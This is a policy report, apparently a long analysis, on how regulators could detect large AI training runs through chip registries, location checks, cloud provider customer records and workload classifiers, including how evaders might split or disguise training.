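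The difficulty of preventing tampering depends on who attempts it. Ansari thinks existing features, such as signed firmware, can in principle stop most companies that merely want to avoid reporting. Well-funded groups could attack a chip's cryptography with commercial equipment. States could alter the circuits themselves, but doing this to thousands of chips one at a time would be economically implausible. The expense would be a weaker obstacle to a training run that needs a few hundred chips than to one of 10²⁶ FLOP. States could also plant a flaw during design or manufacturing, which would affect every chip in a production run. Ansari therefore argues for hardware that shows evidence of tampering, which inspectors can look for, over hardware that nobody can break.

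Most proposals exempt consumer graphics cards. Nobody keeps a full count of these cards, so any estimate of their combined capacity rests on assumptions. If 100 million gaming cards are in use and the average one has a twentieth of an H100's speed, together they would equal 5 million H100s. That would be 24% of world capacity if the data-centre stock is still equivalent to 15.7 million H100s. The stock figure is a year old, and if the stock has doubled since then, the share is 14%. Halving or doubling the number of gaming cards widens the range to 7–39%.

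Much of this capacity is useless for a large training run because most cards have too little memory. If one card in 20 had at least 24 GB and a fifth of an H100's speed, the useful part would be about a million H100-equivalents, or 3 to 6% of the total. The exemption therefore seems right for individual owners, whose privacy matters more than the small risk, but it is harder to justify for organisations that buy in bulk. Matching the 544 H100-equivalents of Rahman's secret 10²⁵ FLOP run would take about 2,700 cards at a fifth of an H100's speed. Distributors could report orders of even a few hundred cards without affecting ordinary gamers.

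### The Chip Security Act

The United States may soon require location checks on exported chips under the Chip Security Act. *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 9 December 2026) reported that the act was in the House's final version of the annual defence bill, which Congress was expected to pass within days. The same package contains the AI Overwatch Act, which would bar sales to China of chips in the class of NVIDIA's Blackwell for at least 18 months.

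*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that a House committee approved in March. The bill gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered exports, so that officials can tell whether someone has diverted them. The department could choose timed signals or settle for periodic audits. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that the bill does not require surprise inspections, so an owner might have time to move chips before the auditors arrive.

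The act covers chips that leave the United States, so it would not reveal undeclared sites used for fragmented training inside the country. Abroad, a chip in an approved place would pass the check whatever it was training. The act would still create landmarks, procedures and experience that a wider registry could use.

Industry has given conflicting indications of whether the checks are practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports a different account from Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsored the bill. He says NVIDIA's representatives told him in technical discussions that they could of course do it. They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not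 respond to requests for comment. The company already has a product, Fleet Intelligence, announced in December 2025. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) describes it as a tool for monitoring chips across data centres, which could indicate what country they are in. NVIDIA would not say whether it could prevent smuggling.

### Privacy, security and buyers' trust

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a chip's location means little without context. A chip in Singapore might run cloud services for an American company or belong to a training cluster whose operator has ties to China. This is true, especially for fragmented training, where every site may look legitimate. It is a better reason to treat a location as a lead for investigators than to stop collecting locations, since a chip in the wrong place is itself evidence.

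NVIDIA objects on security grounds and wants "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." in its chips. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign group's defence of the bill, replies that the bill's text rules out all three. This is fairly convincing for location checks, because the chip only has to sign a number, although any new software gives attackers another target. It doesn't answer the objection to offline licensing, which is a kill switch by design. If an attacker stole the authority's signing key, or the authority's systems failed, chips in hospitals and banks could stop working along with everyone else's.

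A registry raises more serious privacy concerns than the signals do. It would show how much computing power each company owned and where, which competitors and foreign spies would like to know. Ansari also reports warnings that oppressive governments could misuse such a list. CSET recommends that a certified third party run the landmark and reporting servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. The registry could also omit what customers compute, though inspectors would then need other evidence to connect a set of sites to one model.

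Foreign buyers may be harder to satisfy. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* raises the question of whether controls inside chips would preserve global trust in American technology. If buyers turned to suppliers outside the registry, its coverage would shrink. Belfield suggests that, as an inducement, countries that cannot buy normal chips might be allowed ones with network limits. The regulator would get little in return, since those limits do little against low-communication training. Buyers would concede much less by accepting location checks than by accepting licences, which would let a foreign government disable equipment they had paid for. Requiring several governments to agree before anyone could switch off a chip might make licences more acceptable, but nobody has yet worked out such an arrangement in detail.

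## Linking work split across cloud providers

A chip registry records who owns each chip, but when a cloud company rents out one of its chips, the customer decides what the chip computes. To apply a run threshold to a customer who rents from several providers, a regulator has to find the separate orders and add them up.

### What providers already record

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, propose that cloud companies act as intermediaries between AI developers and the state. Governments already use other businesses in this way. Banks have to verify who their customers are and keep records that help to trace illegal money, and airlines check passengers' identities and can refuse to let them board. A cloud company would have four roles:

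- Securer: it protects models and data from theft.
- Record keeper: it stores information about who used how much computing.
- Verifier: it checks customers' identities and some of what they say about their work.
- Enforcer: it refuses or cuts off customers who break the rules.

Record keeping and verification matter most for finding a split training run, and providers already hold much of the information. To reserve machines, a customer has to say how many it wants, of what type and for how long. From that, the provider can work out the most computation the order could have involved. Providers also measure energy use, traffic between machines, and data entering and leaving the data centre to keep their equipment running. Some record how busy each chip is.

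Cloud providers do not normally look at a customer's code, training data or model. They can estimate how much computing a job used and perhaps tell whether it was training, but they cannot tell what data went into the model or whether the customer tested it for dangerous abilities. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing", in which secure hardware proves selected facts about a job without revealing the rest, will eventually let providers check such things.

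The scheme is weaker when the provider and the developer are the same company or close partners. Much of the most advanced AI work is done by the largest cloud companies or in partnership with them. Heim and colleagues want the same duties to apply when a company supplies its own computing, but that company would then be reporting on itself. Outside auditors would have to do the checking that an independent provider could do for a rented cluster.

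### Know-your-customer checks

Adding up a customer's orders requires knowing that they come from the same customer. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require a provider to establish who its customers are. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed them for cloud companies after noticing a gap in US export controls. The controls restricted the sale of advanced chips to certain buyers but let those buyers use them over the internet.

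Cloud companies already collect names, billing addresses, card details and the internet addresses customers connect from. These details may not show that two customers are subsidiaries of one company. To apply a run threshold, providers would need to find out who ultimately controls each customer, as banks often have to do for companies that open accounts.

Banking also offers a precedent for dealing with customers who split up their business to avoid a report. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and federal law makes it a crime to break up deposits to avoid the report, even if the money is legal. A law on AI could likewise ban splitting computing work across providers to avoid a report. Prosecutors would have to prove that the customer intended to avoid the report, though, and a customer who used three providers could plausibly answer that no single one had enough free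 chips.

Compute structuring is in one way easier to investigate than the structuring of bank deposits. Unlike deposits, the parts of a training run must exchange updates or pass on a partly trained model. But a cloud provider has to infer what a customer's chips were doing, whereas a bank knows exactly how much money a customer deposited.

### Seferis and Fist's method

The most detailed proposal for finding split runs comes from Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*. It rests on five assumptions:

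1. Fewer than ten cloud providers can host the training of a leading model.
2. Providers can record the main measurements of each job without invading customers' privacy.
3. Providers can run KYC checks.
4. Providers can report large jobs and their owners to one another or to a central body.
5. Developers want to finish a leading model within about 18 months.

The second and third are reasonable because they mostly extend what providers do now. The fourth describes something that hardly exists yet, and Seferis and Fist regard it mainly as a political problem because countries would have to agree on common procedures. A central body seems a better recipient than rival cloud companies, which have commercial reasons to keep their customer lists from one another.

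The fifth assumption determines what counts as success. Seferis and Fist consider a method "effectively safe" if it makes secret training take at least three years, because the leading models will be more capable by then. This makes sense for a law aimed at the most advanced developers, but it would not satisfy a treaty like MIRI's, which bans models above a fixed size however long they take to train.

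A customer could split or alter the work in three ways. In sequential structuring, one job trains the model for a while and another continues from the partly trained result, perhaps with a different provider. In parallel structuring, several jobs train copies of the model at the same time and exchange updates. In masking, the customer makes training look like something else, such as a weather simulation or the running of a finished model. Seferis and Fist think sequential structuring is the simplest and most economical, because the technical work stays almost the same and only the bookings change.

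Their first algorithm sorts individual jobs:

1. The provider identifies the customer and asks what the job is for. If the customer says training, the provider records it as training.
2. Otherwise the provider compares three measurements with fixed limits: the total number of operations (C), the operations per second (R) and the speed of the links between machines (B).
3. A job that reaches all three limits counts as "training", and one that reaches only one or two as "potentially training". A job that reaches none counts as "non-training".

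The second algorithm adds up each customer's jobs, including those booked for the future:

1. It gathers every job that could be training.
2. For each period between the start of the first job and the end of the last, it looks for jobs that follow one another and adds their operations together.
3. It looks for jobs that run at the same time and exchange more than a set amount of data, D, and adds those together too.
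4. It does the same for mixtures of sequential and parallel jobs.
5. If any total reaches the legal threshold, or the combined speed reaches R, it marks the customer for inspection.

Suppose the legal threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP and a customer books three jobs of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, one after another. No single job reaches the threshold, but the total of 1.2 × 10²⁶ does. If the customer booked all three in advance, the regulator could ask questions before the first one began.

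Seferis and Fist give masking little attention in the algorithms because they argue that it can only add activity. A customer can surround training with other traffic, but the training still needs its operations, and those alone are enough for the first algorithm to record the job as potentially training. This argument is strong for total compute, and it means the method can work even with a poor classifier, though it then requires more inspections. The argument is weaker for the link speed B, because low-communication training has reduced the speed that a run needs.

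Seferis and Fist support these claims by reasoning through scenarios. They did not test the algorithms on real cloud records, so nobody knows how many customers the method would flag in practice.

### One run among nine providers

If a customer divided a run of 10²⁶ FLOP equally among nine providers, each would receive about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP of work. At 40% utilisation, that would keep about 3,250 H100s busy for 100 days, so every provider would know it had a large customer. But if providers had to report only jobs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more, none would have to report its share.

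The reporting threshold for providers therefore has to be well below the threshold at which a developer's duties begin. With a reporting threshold of 10²⁵, all nine providers would file a report. Seferis and Fist suggest a reporting threshold of 10²⁴ for a legal threshold of 10²⁶, which would cover a run split into up to 100 equal parts. For the EU's legal threshold of 10²⁵, the same margin gives a reporting threshold of 10²³.

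The nine reports are of little use unless they carry the same customer identifier. Seferis and Fist suggest using codes instead of legal names to protect privacy. The code would have to come from the regulator or a common source such as a company registration number, because if each provider invented its own, one customer would look like nine. Subsidiaries of the same parent company would also need to share a code.

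Regulators may need to exchange reports as well. If the nine providers were split evenly among three countries, each national regulator would see a total of 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a third of the threshold. According to Heim and colleagues, customers could also move their work to countries with weaker rules if there were no international agreement.

A lower reporting threshold covers many more ordinary customers. The H100 counts in the table assume peak speed, because the first algorithm counts the operations a job could theoretically perform. The last column is an upper limit that assumes all the world's H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI estimates at 15.7 million, spend the year on jobs just large enough to report.

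| Reporting line | Equal parts of a 10²⁶ run it can cover | H100s that reach it in 100 days | Most reportable jobs a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 1 | 11,700 | 4,900 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 10 | 1,170 | 49,000 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 100 | 117 | 490,000 |
| 10²³ FLOP | 1,000 | 12 | 4.9 million |

The real numbers would be much smaller, since many companies use their own chips and some jobs are far above the threshold. But every tenfold cut in the threshold allows ten times as many reports, and the additional ones come from increasingly ordinary users. Four standard servers with eight H100s each would reach a threshold of 10²⁴ operations in a year. A business might use that much computing to run a customer-service chatbot, and the first algorithm would classify this as possible training based on total operations alone.

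Seferis and Fist accept false alarms because missing a dangerous run would be worse, and they expect the burden to be tolerable because few companies can afford to train a leading model. Few customers can afford to train near 10²⁶ FLOP, but a medium-sized business can afford four servers. Most reports at the lower levels should therefore go only to a computer that adds up each customer's total, and an inspector should become involved only when that total approaches the legal threshold.

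The speed limit R needs the same treatment. Seferis and Fist want it low enough that training a leading model at that speed would take three to four years. For 10²⁶ FLOP in three years, R comes to about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, the peak speed of some 1,070 H100s. Exceeding either the total or the speed limit is enough to mark a customer for inspection, so a weather service that rented 1,100 H100s for an afternoon would be marked. Applying the speed limit only to customers whose total is at least 10²⁴ FLOP would remove such cases without exempting any run headed for 10²⁶.

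The rule for sequential jobs is also broad. It adds up all of a customer's successive jobs that might be training, whether or not a later job continues an earlier one. A company that trained 20 unrelated models of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP each would reach the threshold of 10²⁶, though no single model came near it. Its engineers could clear this up by showing the inspector where each run began.

### When the parts barely communicate

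Successive jobs for the same customer are fairly easy to add up because the rule does not depend on traffic between them. Parallel jobs are harder because the algorithm combines them only if they exchange more than a threshold amount of data, D. Seferis and Fist would set D by multiplying the size of a leading model by the number of updates, then lowering the result by a few orders of magnitude to be safe.

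DeepSeek-V3 illustrates how low the limit, D, would have to be. With 671 billion parameters at 32 bits each and 235,000 updates, conventional training would send about 630,000 terabytes from each copy of the model. Setting D a thousand times lower gives 630 terabytes. But exchanging 4-bit updates every 500 steps would reduce the traffic to about 160 terabytes, so D would need to be about 63 terabytes, a ten-thousandth of the conventional figure. Replacing the 4-bit updates with the 146-fold compression used for Covenant-72B would reduce the traffic to only about 9 terabytes.

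Backing up such a model once to another provider would transfer roughly 10 terabytes, so volume alone cannot distinguish a split run from ordinary work at that level. The direction of traffic would help, because a backup mostly travels one way, while each part of a split run both sends and receives updates. Providers could record the volume, direction and destination of the data. If the destination is a storage company, as it was for Covenant-72B, the regulator would need that company's records to connect the parts.

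Seferis and Fist gave three reasons to think their method would still work against low-communication training. First, even a thousandfold reduction in traffic would leave a large and noticeable amount, especially as training normally needs to exchange little data with the outside world. Second, the exchanges would come at regular intervals and so form a recognisable pattern. Third, experiments with low-communication training had reached only about a billion parameters, far below the leading models.

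The last of these is out of date, since Covenant-72B is 72 times as large. Kryś and colleagues doubt the second and think developers could disguise the pattern of exchanges. INTELLECT-1's nodes exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes. Decoupled DiLoCo lets sites work at different speeds, so exchanges may be irregular even when nobody is trying to hide anything. A regulator should therefore rely more on customer records and total traffic than on timing.

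Kryś and colleagues accept that providers might detect parallel structuring from data volumes and internet addresses, but they expect this to be difficult unless providers share information. They also think that work on KYC checks and job monitoring is moving too slowly. These objections mainly concern the present situation and do not refute Seferis and Fist, whose method assumes that providers already share information.

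Seferis and Fist acknowledge that the second algorithm fails when the parts of a training run exchange almost no data. Researchers have trained several specialist networks separately and then combined them into one model with a final round of training. Such jobs produce no traffic for the algorithm to detect until the networks are combined. It is not known how well this approach works for leading models. Seferis and Fist add that many small jobs would be harder to find than a few large ones, and that advances of this kind might make it necessary to have chips certify what they compute. They cite an estimate that integrating that technology into chips and servers would take two to four years.

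A rule could avoid this problem by adding up all of a customer's potential training, whether or not the jobs exchange data. It would flag many more innocent customers, but it depends only on knowing each customer's true identity and total compute. The extra false flags seem acceptable for the largest customers, who are few and have engineers available to answer questions.

Where records cannot settle the matter, inspectors could examine flagged jobs at random. If they examined one in ten, and recognised half the parts of a split run that they examined, the chance of catching a run in nine flagged parts would be:

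1 − (1 − 0.1 × 0.5)⁹ ≈ 37%

Splitting the run further would raise this chance as long as each part still reached the reporting threshold. That is another reason to set the threshold low, although a 37% chance would deter an evader only if the penalty were heavy.

### Small clouds and rental markets

The assumption of fewer than ten providers seems too optimistic for split runs. It refers to companies that can host an entire leading training run, but a customer who splits the work only needs each provider to host one part. A ninth of a 10²⁶ run takes thousands of H100s, which limits the choice of provider. A hundredth takes about 290 H100s for 100 days, which many more companies can supply.

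Some chips are rented through marketplaces that match owners of spare chips with renters. The marketplace may never possess the machines, and the owner may know nothing about the renter. Orion-100B was trained on rented chips in five data centres, which shows that assembling a small network is already practical.

A know-your-customer (KYC) rule written for companies that own data centres could miss services that rent out other people's chips. The simplest fix would be to apply the rule to whoever takes the customer's payment or assigns the machines. A marketplace that did both could see more easily than any individual owner that one customer had hired chips in many places. In peer-to-peer systems with no company in the middle, the rule could apply only to the owners, and it would be unrealistic to expect everyone who owns a few chips to investigate customers.

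Small providers also have less money for compliance. A reporting duty triggered by a customer's total computing use across providers would not spare them the expense, because a small provider cannot know what its customer has rented elsewhere. Small providers could instead send the regulator a basic monthly record of customer codes, chip types and hours. In the United States, constitutional limits on searches would affect how much of this information the government could demand.

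### American rules on customers and remote access

The United States has tried twice to require customer checks. A January 2021 order from President Trump called for cloud companies to verify foreign customers. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 added a duty to report foreign customers who trained highly capable models. The Commerce Department proposed a rule combining the two in January 2024 but had not finalized it when Trump revoked Biden's order a year later. The rule would have covered only foreign customers. Heim and colleagues recommended extending such records to domestic customers, because without them a regulator could not detect an American developer that split its training across providers.

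Issues in Science and Technology's *Closing the Remote Access Loop* still describes the lack of oversight as a glaring gap and calls for providers to verify customers and report to federal authorities. It gives the example of Shenzhen University, which is linked to the Chinese government and used A100 and H100 chips through Amazon's cloud service. The case became public only because Reuters journalists went through Chinese procurement documents.

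That access was possible because export controls applied to the chips and not to their use from abroad. BIS concluded in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that supplying computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its rules, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The agency has since introduced controls gradually. A January rule (Federal Register, 2026) allows some chip exports to China if the recipient runs "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to prevent unauthorised remote access to the chips. Exporters must also give BIS lists of intended remote users with ties to eight places, including China, Russia and Iran (PolicyRisk, *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*).

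A broader rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It is an interim final rule, so it applies immediately while the agency collects comments, which are due by 19 January 2027. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around the chip restrictions by using data centres in third countries. It requires a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if the exporter knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies that have their headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

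Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, puts the limit at 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's score is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number, so an H100 scores about 990 × 16, or 15,840. The limit therefore equals roughly 760 H100s, which would take about 13 months to perform 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% utilisation.

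Although this rule is an export control and not a law on AI training, it addresses fragmentation more directly than Executive Order 14110 did. The limit applies to one data centre or to all "linked data centers" together, meaning facilities whose network connections let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator cannot stay below the limit by dividing a Chinese customer's chips among several of its own connected buildings. The rule also covers later changes of use, so an operator that bought chips for permitted customers may need a licence before renting them to restricted ones. Data centres that already serve restricted customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

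The rule is less clear when a customer rents from unrelated companies. A Chinese firm with 500 H100s at each of four providers would have 2,000 in all, well above the limit. The four data centres might count as linked if the customer's software made them work on one model, but the definition seems to have been written for a single operator's network. Each provider would also need to know about the other three before it had the "knowledge" that triggers the licence requirement. Morrison Foerster expects the limit and the method of adding up sites to be important subjects for comment. BIS could use the comment period to say whether links created by a customer count, and to require the reports needed to detect them.

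Congress has been considering a more general law, the Remote Access Security Act, which would redefine exports to include remote access to computing (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). If BIS then issued rules under it, providers would have to verify that their buyers and end users were either unrestricted or licensed. Egan, in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service*, favours controlling access through the cloud because this can be more flexible and precise than restricting chips, and can focus on the heaviest users.

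There is also a case for leaving cloud access open. Carnegie Endowment points out that Chinese companies' use of American clouds gives the US government some view of their activities, preserves American companies' market share and leaves Washington with leverage for later. That view depends on good records, however, and in the Shenzhen case journalists found the customer. Customer checks and usage reports could give the government that view without a ban, and would also help to find training runs split across providers by customers of any nationality.

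## Telling training from other work on a monitored chip

Seferis and Fist's method of adding up a customer's jobs relies mainly on how large and fast each job is, so it would flag a business with a busy chatbot. A provider that could recognise training would raise fewer false alarms. Workload classification is an attempt to recognise training from outside signals, such as power draw, without looking at the customer's code or data.

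### Why training leaves physical traces

Because of the backward pass, training takes roughly three times as much computation per token as inference, and about three times the energy. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, treat this as a constraint that no developer can escape, since a program without the backward pass would not be training anything. (Rahman is the MIRI researcher who simulated undeclared sites.)

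An inspector can learn more about whether a chip is training a model from how its power draw changes over time than from its total energy use. Running a model on three million tokens can take as much energy as training it on one million, and the inspector seldom knows how many tokens the chip has processed. During training, the chip draws less power when it updates the model's parameters than during the forward and backward passes, because it spends most of the update moving numbers in and out of memory. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that this update did the most to distinguish training from inference.

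When many chips train one model, they compute together and then pause together to exchange results, about once a second, which causes large peaks in power use. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study of cloud data centres in which training came within about 3% of the hardware's maximum power, and inference within about 21%.

Low-communication training should leave much the same traces on each chip as ordinary training. A DiLoCo node runs hundreds of steps between synchronizations, but each step still includes the forward pass, the backward pass and the update. Rahman and Tajdari did not test this, because all their experiments ran on single machines with at most eight chips.

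### Nine signals, read once a second

NVIDIA's chips already report a good deal about their own activity, and reading these reports does not slow them down. Rahman and Tajdari used nine signals:

- how busy the processor is, and how busy the memory is
- how much memory is in use
- power draw and temperature
- the clock speeds of the processor and the memory
- the data sent to the rest of the computer, and the data received from it

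They recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of GPU, from a laptop card to the B200. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. The classifier works in three steps:

1. It divides the readings into short windows, which lasted 30 seconds in the main test.
2. It calculates 166 statistics for each window, such as the average power and how regularly the power rises and falls.
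3. It passes the statistics to 400 decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions, which vote on whether the chip was training.

The classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It recognised 98.9% of training (its recall) and wrongly flagged 3.06% of everything else (its false-positive rate).

Rahman and Tajdari tested the classifier on unfamiliar hardware by leaving out one GPU model at a time, building the classifier from the other eight and trying it on the ninth. It scored 100% on eight of the nine models, and the paper gives both 99.4% and 99.8% for the other, the B200. These scores are probably higher than the overall 98.2% because the classifier had already seen many of the same programs running on other chips. Variety in the examples matters a great deal, since classifiers built from a single consumer card were often right less than half the time on data-centre chips.

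Earlier research had dealt with customers who were not hiding anything. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022) published labelled recordings of AI training jobs that researchers could use to build classifiers. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, classifiers built on this data reached 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but as of April 2026 nobody had systematically tested such classifiers against deliberate evasion. Heim and colleagues had warned that results like these might not apply to the most advanced work in commercial data centres.

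### How well it copes with disguised training

Rahman and Tajdari then tried to defeat their own classifier. Over five rounds, they disguised training in 20 ways and used the new examples to improve the classifier after each round. Detection was at least 90% for 15 of the 20 disguises, even when the classifier had never seen that type before. It fell to 43–87% for the hardest unseen disguises, which exploited knowledge of how the classifier worked. Once the classifier had learned from examples of a disguise, it caught every case.

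Rahman and Tajdari call an evader with inside knowledge of the classifier a "disaster scenario for governance". *Whitebox evasion is the baseline for GPU workload*, a forum post replying to the study, objects that this would be normal under a treaty, because rival states would not accept a classifier they could not inspect. That seems right, so a treaty's drafters should plan around the 43–87% range. A cloud company that keeps its classifier private can expect to do better against ordinary customers.

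### Why most alarms could be false

In Rahman and Tajdari's tests, 97.4% of alarms were correct, but 62% of the runs were training. An inspector at a site that has declared only inference should expect training to be far rarer. Suppose the inspector monitors 100,000 chips and one in 1,000 is training:

- The classifier flags about 99 of the 100 chips that are training.
- It also flags 3.06% of the other 99,900 chips, or about 3,057.

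Only about 3% of the 3,156 alarms are correct. In general, if p is the share of chips that are training, r the recall and f the false-positive rate:

share of alarms that are correct = (p × r) / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

The table applies the same recall and false-positive rate to other cases.

| Chips that are training | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 97% |
| 1 in 10 | 78% |
| 1 in 100 | 25% |
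| 1 in 1,000 | 3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.3% |

Even if only 3% of alarms are correct, they help inspectors decide where to look first. An inspector who checked chips at random would find one being used for training in every 1,000 checks, while one who followed the alarms would find one in every 32. But 3% is far too low to justify a penalty or an automatic shutdown. The regulator can also raise the classifier's alarm threshold to reduce false alarms, though it will then miss more training.

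### What repeated readings can repair

A chip read in successive 30-second windows produces 2,880 results a day, and at a false-positive rate of 3.06%, about 88 of them would be false alarms. If errors in different windows were independent, requiring three alarms in a row would cut the false-positive rate to 0.0306³, or about 3 in 100,000, and the classifier would still catch 97% of training. If one chip in 1,000 were training, about 97% of alarms would then be correct.

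However, errors are not independent. Repetition removes errors caused by a passing event, such as a burst of unusual requests, but errors caused by the kind of work a chip does recur for as long as it does that work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had published. One of them labelled as training every window in which a model was reading users' prompts. If all the errors in the example above were of this kind, only 3% of alarms would be correct however long the inspector watched.

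Watching for longer can also catch training that short checks miss. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a power meter for a whole data centre and searched its readings for the rhythm of synchronised training. The best disguise they found hid training in up to 73% of five-minute windows. Over a full day, the detector caught 87% of these disguised runs, with false alarms on 3 of 2,000 simulated days without a hidden run. For nearly all the runs it missed, the evidence did not build up over time, so watching for longer would not have helped. The detector also responds to any regular cycle of about the right speed, so a program that isn't training but has such a cycle could set it off day after day.

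Kimpson's own approach checks whether a chip is doing the work its operator declared. Inspectors first record the electrical current the chip draws during each kind of permitted work, and the monitor looks for current that doesn't match. It raises an alarm when three of five successive windows fail to match. In tests with a small model on one H200, it caught all 188 scored episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds of the start, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The chip was idle for all but about half an hour of those 8.8 hours, so the single false alarm is weak evidence of how often false alarms would occur in a busy data centre. Even at that rate, 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day.

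The method also depends on the quality of the recordings. When the recordings all came from a single day, the monitor flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. With a faulty set, it can fail to raise an alarm while the chip trains. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording and then check that the monitor detects known training. An alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared, which may have an innocent explanation. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which starts an inquiry but doesn't prove anything by itself.

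### Who can trust the readings

Rahman and Tajdari's results all assume that the readings are genuine. This is fairly safe when a cloud company monitors its customers, because the company controls the machine and a customer normally controls only the programs it runs. Classification could therefore help oversee work split across providers quite soon.

An organisation that owns its chips controls the software that reports the signals, and could invent readings or replay old ones from permitted work. Rahman and Tajdari say that monitoring such an owner would require three protections, which would have to come from hardware-enabled mechanisms:

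- The monitor must get its readings from a source that the owner cannot alter.
- The chip must sign the readings, so that nobody can replace them on the way to the inspector.
- The machine must prove that it is running the approved monitoring program.

Inspectors can instead bring their own instruments. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of an H200 chip and recorded the current while it ran 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier used five seconds of these readings to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen before. Most disguised training remained easy to detect. The detection rate for the hardest type was 48–88%, depending on the model, and an additional check raised it to at least 98%. An operator cannot forge these readings with software, but inspectors need physical access to the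 chip and probably a continuing presence at the site.

Simpler meters can help expose false reports. Rahman and Tajdari plugged a desktop computer into a household power meter for 49 of their workloads, and the meter's readings closely tracked the chip's. During some disguised runs, the meter also picked up extra activity elsewhere in the computer that did not appear in the chip's own signals.

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for an inspector who can trust neither the computer nor its GPU. The inspector sends the chip puzzles and times the answers, since a chip busy with other work responds more slowly. In one version, the inspector fills 60 GB of an H100's memory with random data and asks questions about it at unpredictable moments. If the owner has moved the data elsewhere to make room for a large model, the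 answer arrives more than a third of a second late.

The method shows that someone is using the chip heavily, but it cannot tell training from inference. It could still expose an owner who falsely claimed that a chip was idle. Monfared and colleagues used inference as the competing work in the tests and did not measure error rates. A drawback is that the random data takes up three quarters of the chip's memory.

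None of these methods lets a regulator monitor privately owned gaming cards. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier worked on the three consumer cards they tested, but the readings stay on the owner's computer, and no regulator has a way to collect them or to check that they are genuine. For a volunteer run like Pluralis-8B, an authority would learn more from the organiser than from the cards. Rahman and Tajdari also tested only NVIDIA chips, so their results don't cover professional hardware from Google, AMD or Huawei.

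### From a training chip to a training run

Even a perfect classifier would show only that a chip was training, not whether the run exceeded a threshold, because thresholds apply to the total computation used to train one model. An H100 adapting a small model for a hospital would be flagged in the same way as one of the 544 in Rahman's simulated run of 10²⁵ FLOP. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that power draw alone only weakly limits the possible amount of computing, so measuring it cannot place a run above or below a threshold either.

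Reinforcement learning causes the opposite difficulty. Some machines generate attempts at problems, which are then used to train a model. A classifier would correctly report that these machines were running a model, so a regulator who counted only the chips flagged as training would find about a fifth of the total in a run like INTELLECT-2.

Showing that several sites are part of one training run therefore takes other evidence. Customer records, payments and shared staff can show common control. Network records can show that the sites exchanged data, and *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a way to find out later what the data was. Devices on every cable in and out of a data centre would store a short mathematical fingerprint of everything that passed through. An auditor could then demand the original data, confirm that it matched the fingerprint and have a secure facility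 examine it. If the data was parameter updates that another site had received, the two sites were very probably working together.

MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes records that would show when each forward pass ran and on which hardware. Inspectors would check a random sample of the records by repeating the computation. The records could distinguish training from inference and show which model a chip was working on, but only if the operator cooperates, either voluntarily or because a treaty requires it.

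The models may be the best evidence that two sites are training together. If inspectors copied the model at each of two DiLoCo sites just after an exchange, billions of weights would match, which would not happen by chance in separate runs. The inspectors would first have to rule out that both sites had downloaded the same published model.

The number of sites inspectors need to link depends on the compute threshold. Sixteen H100s at 40% utilisation perform about 4 × 10²³ FLOP in two years. If Rahman's 544 chips were spread over 34 sites of this size, inspectors would need evidence from about 25 of them to prove from hardware alone that the run had passed 10²⁵ FLOP, but only three to prove a breach of MIRI's proposed ban at 10²⁴. A single site might be enough if its records included the size of the model and the total amount of training text, because inspectors could use these to calculate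 the compute for the whole run.

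## Finding sites that nobody has declared

Chip registries, customer records and workload monitors cover machines that someone has reported, rented out or opened to inspectors. If an organisation obtains chips quietly and runs them on its own premises, none of the three covers it until an investigator finds one of its buildings.

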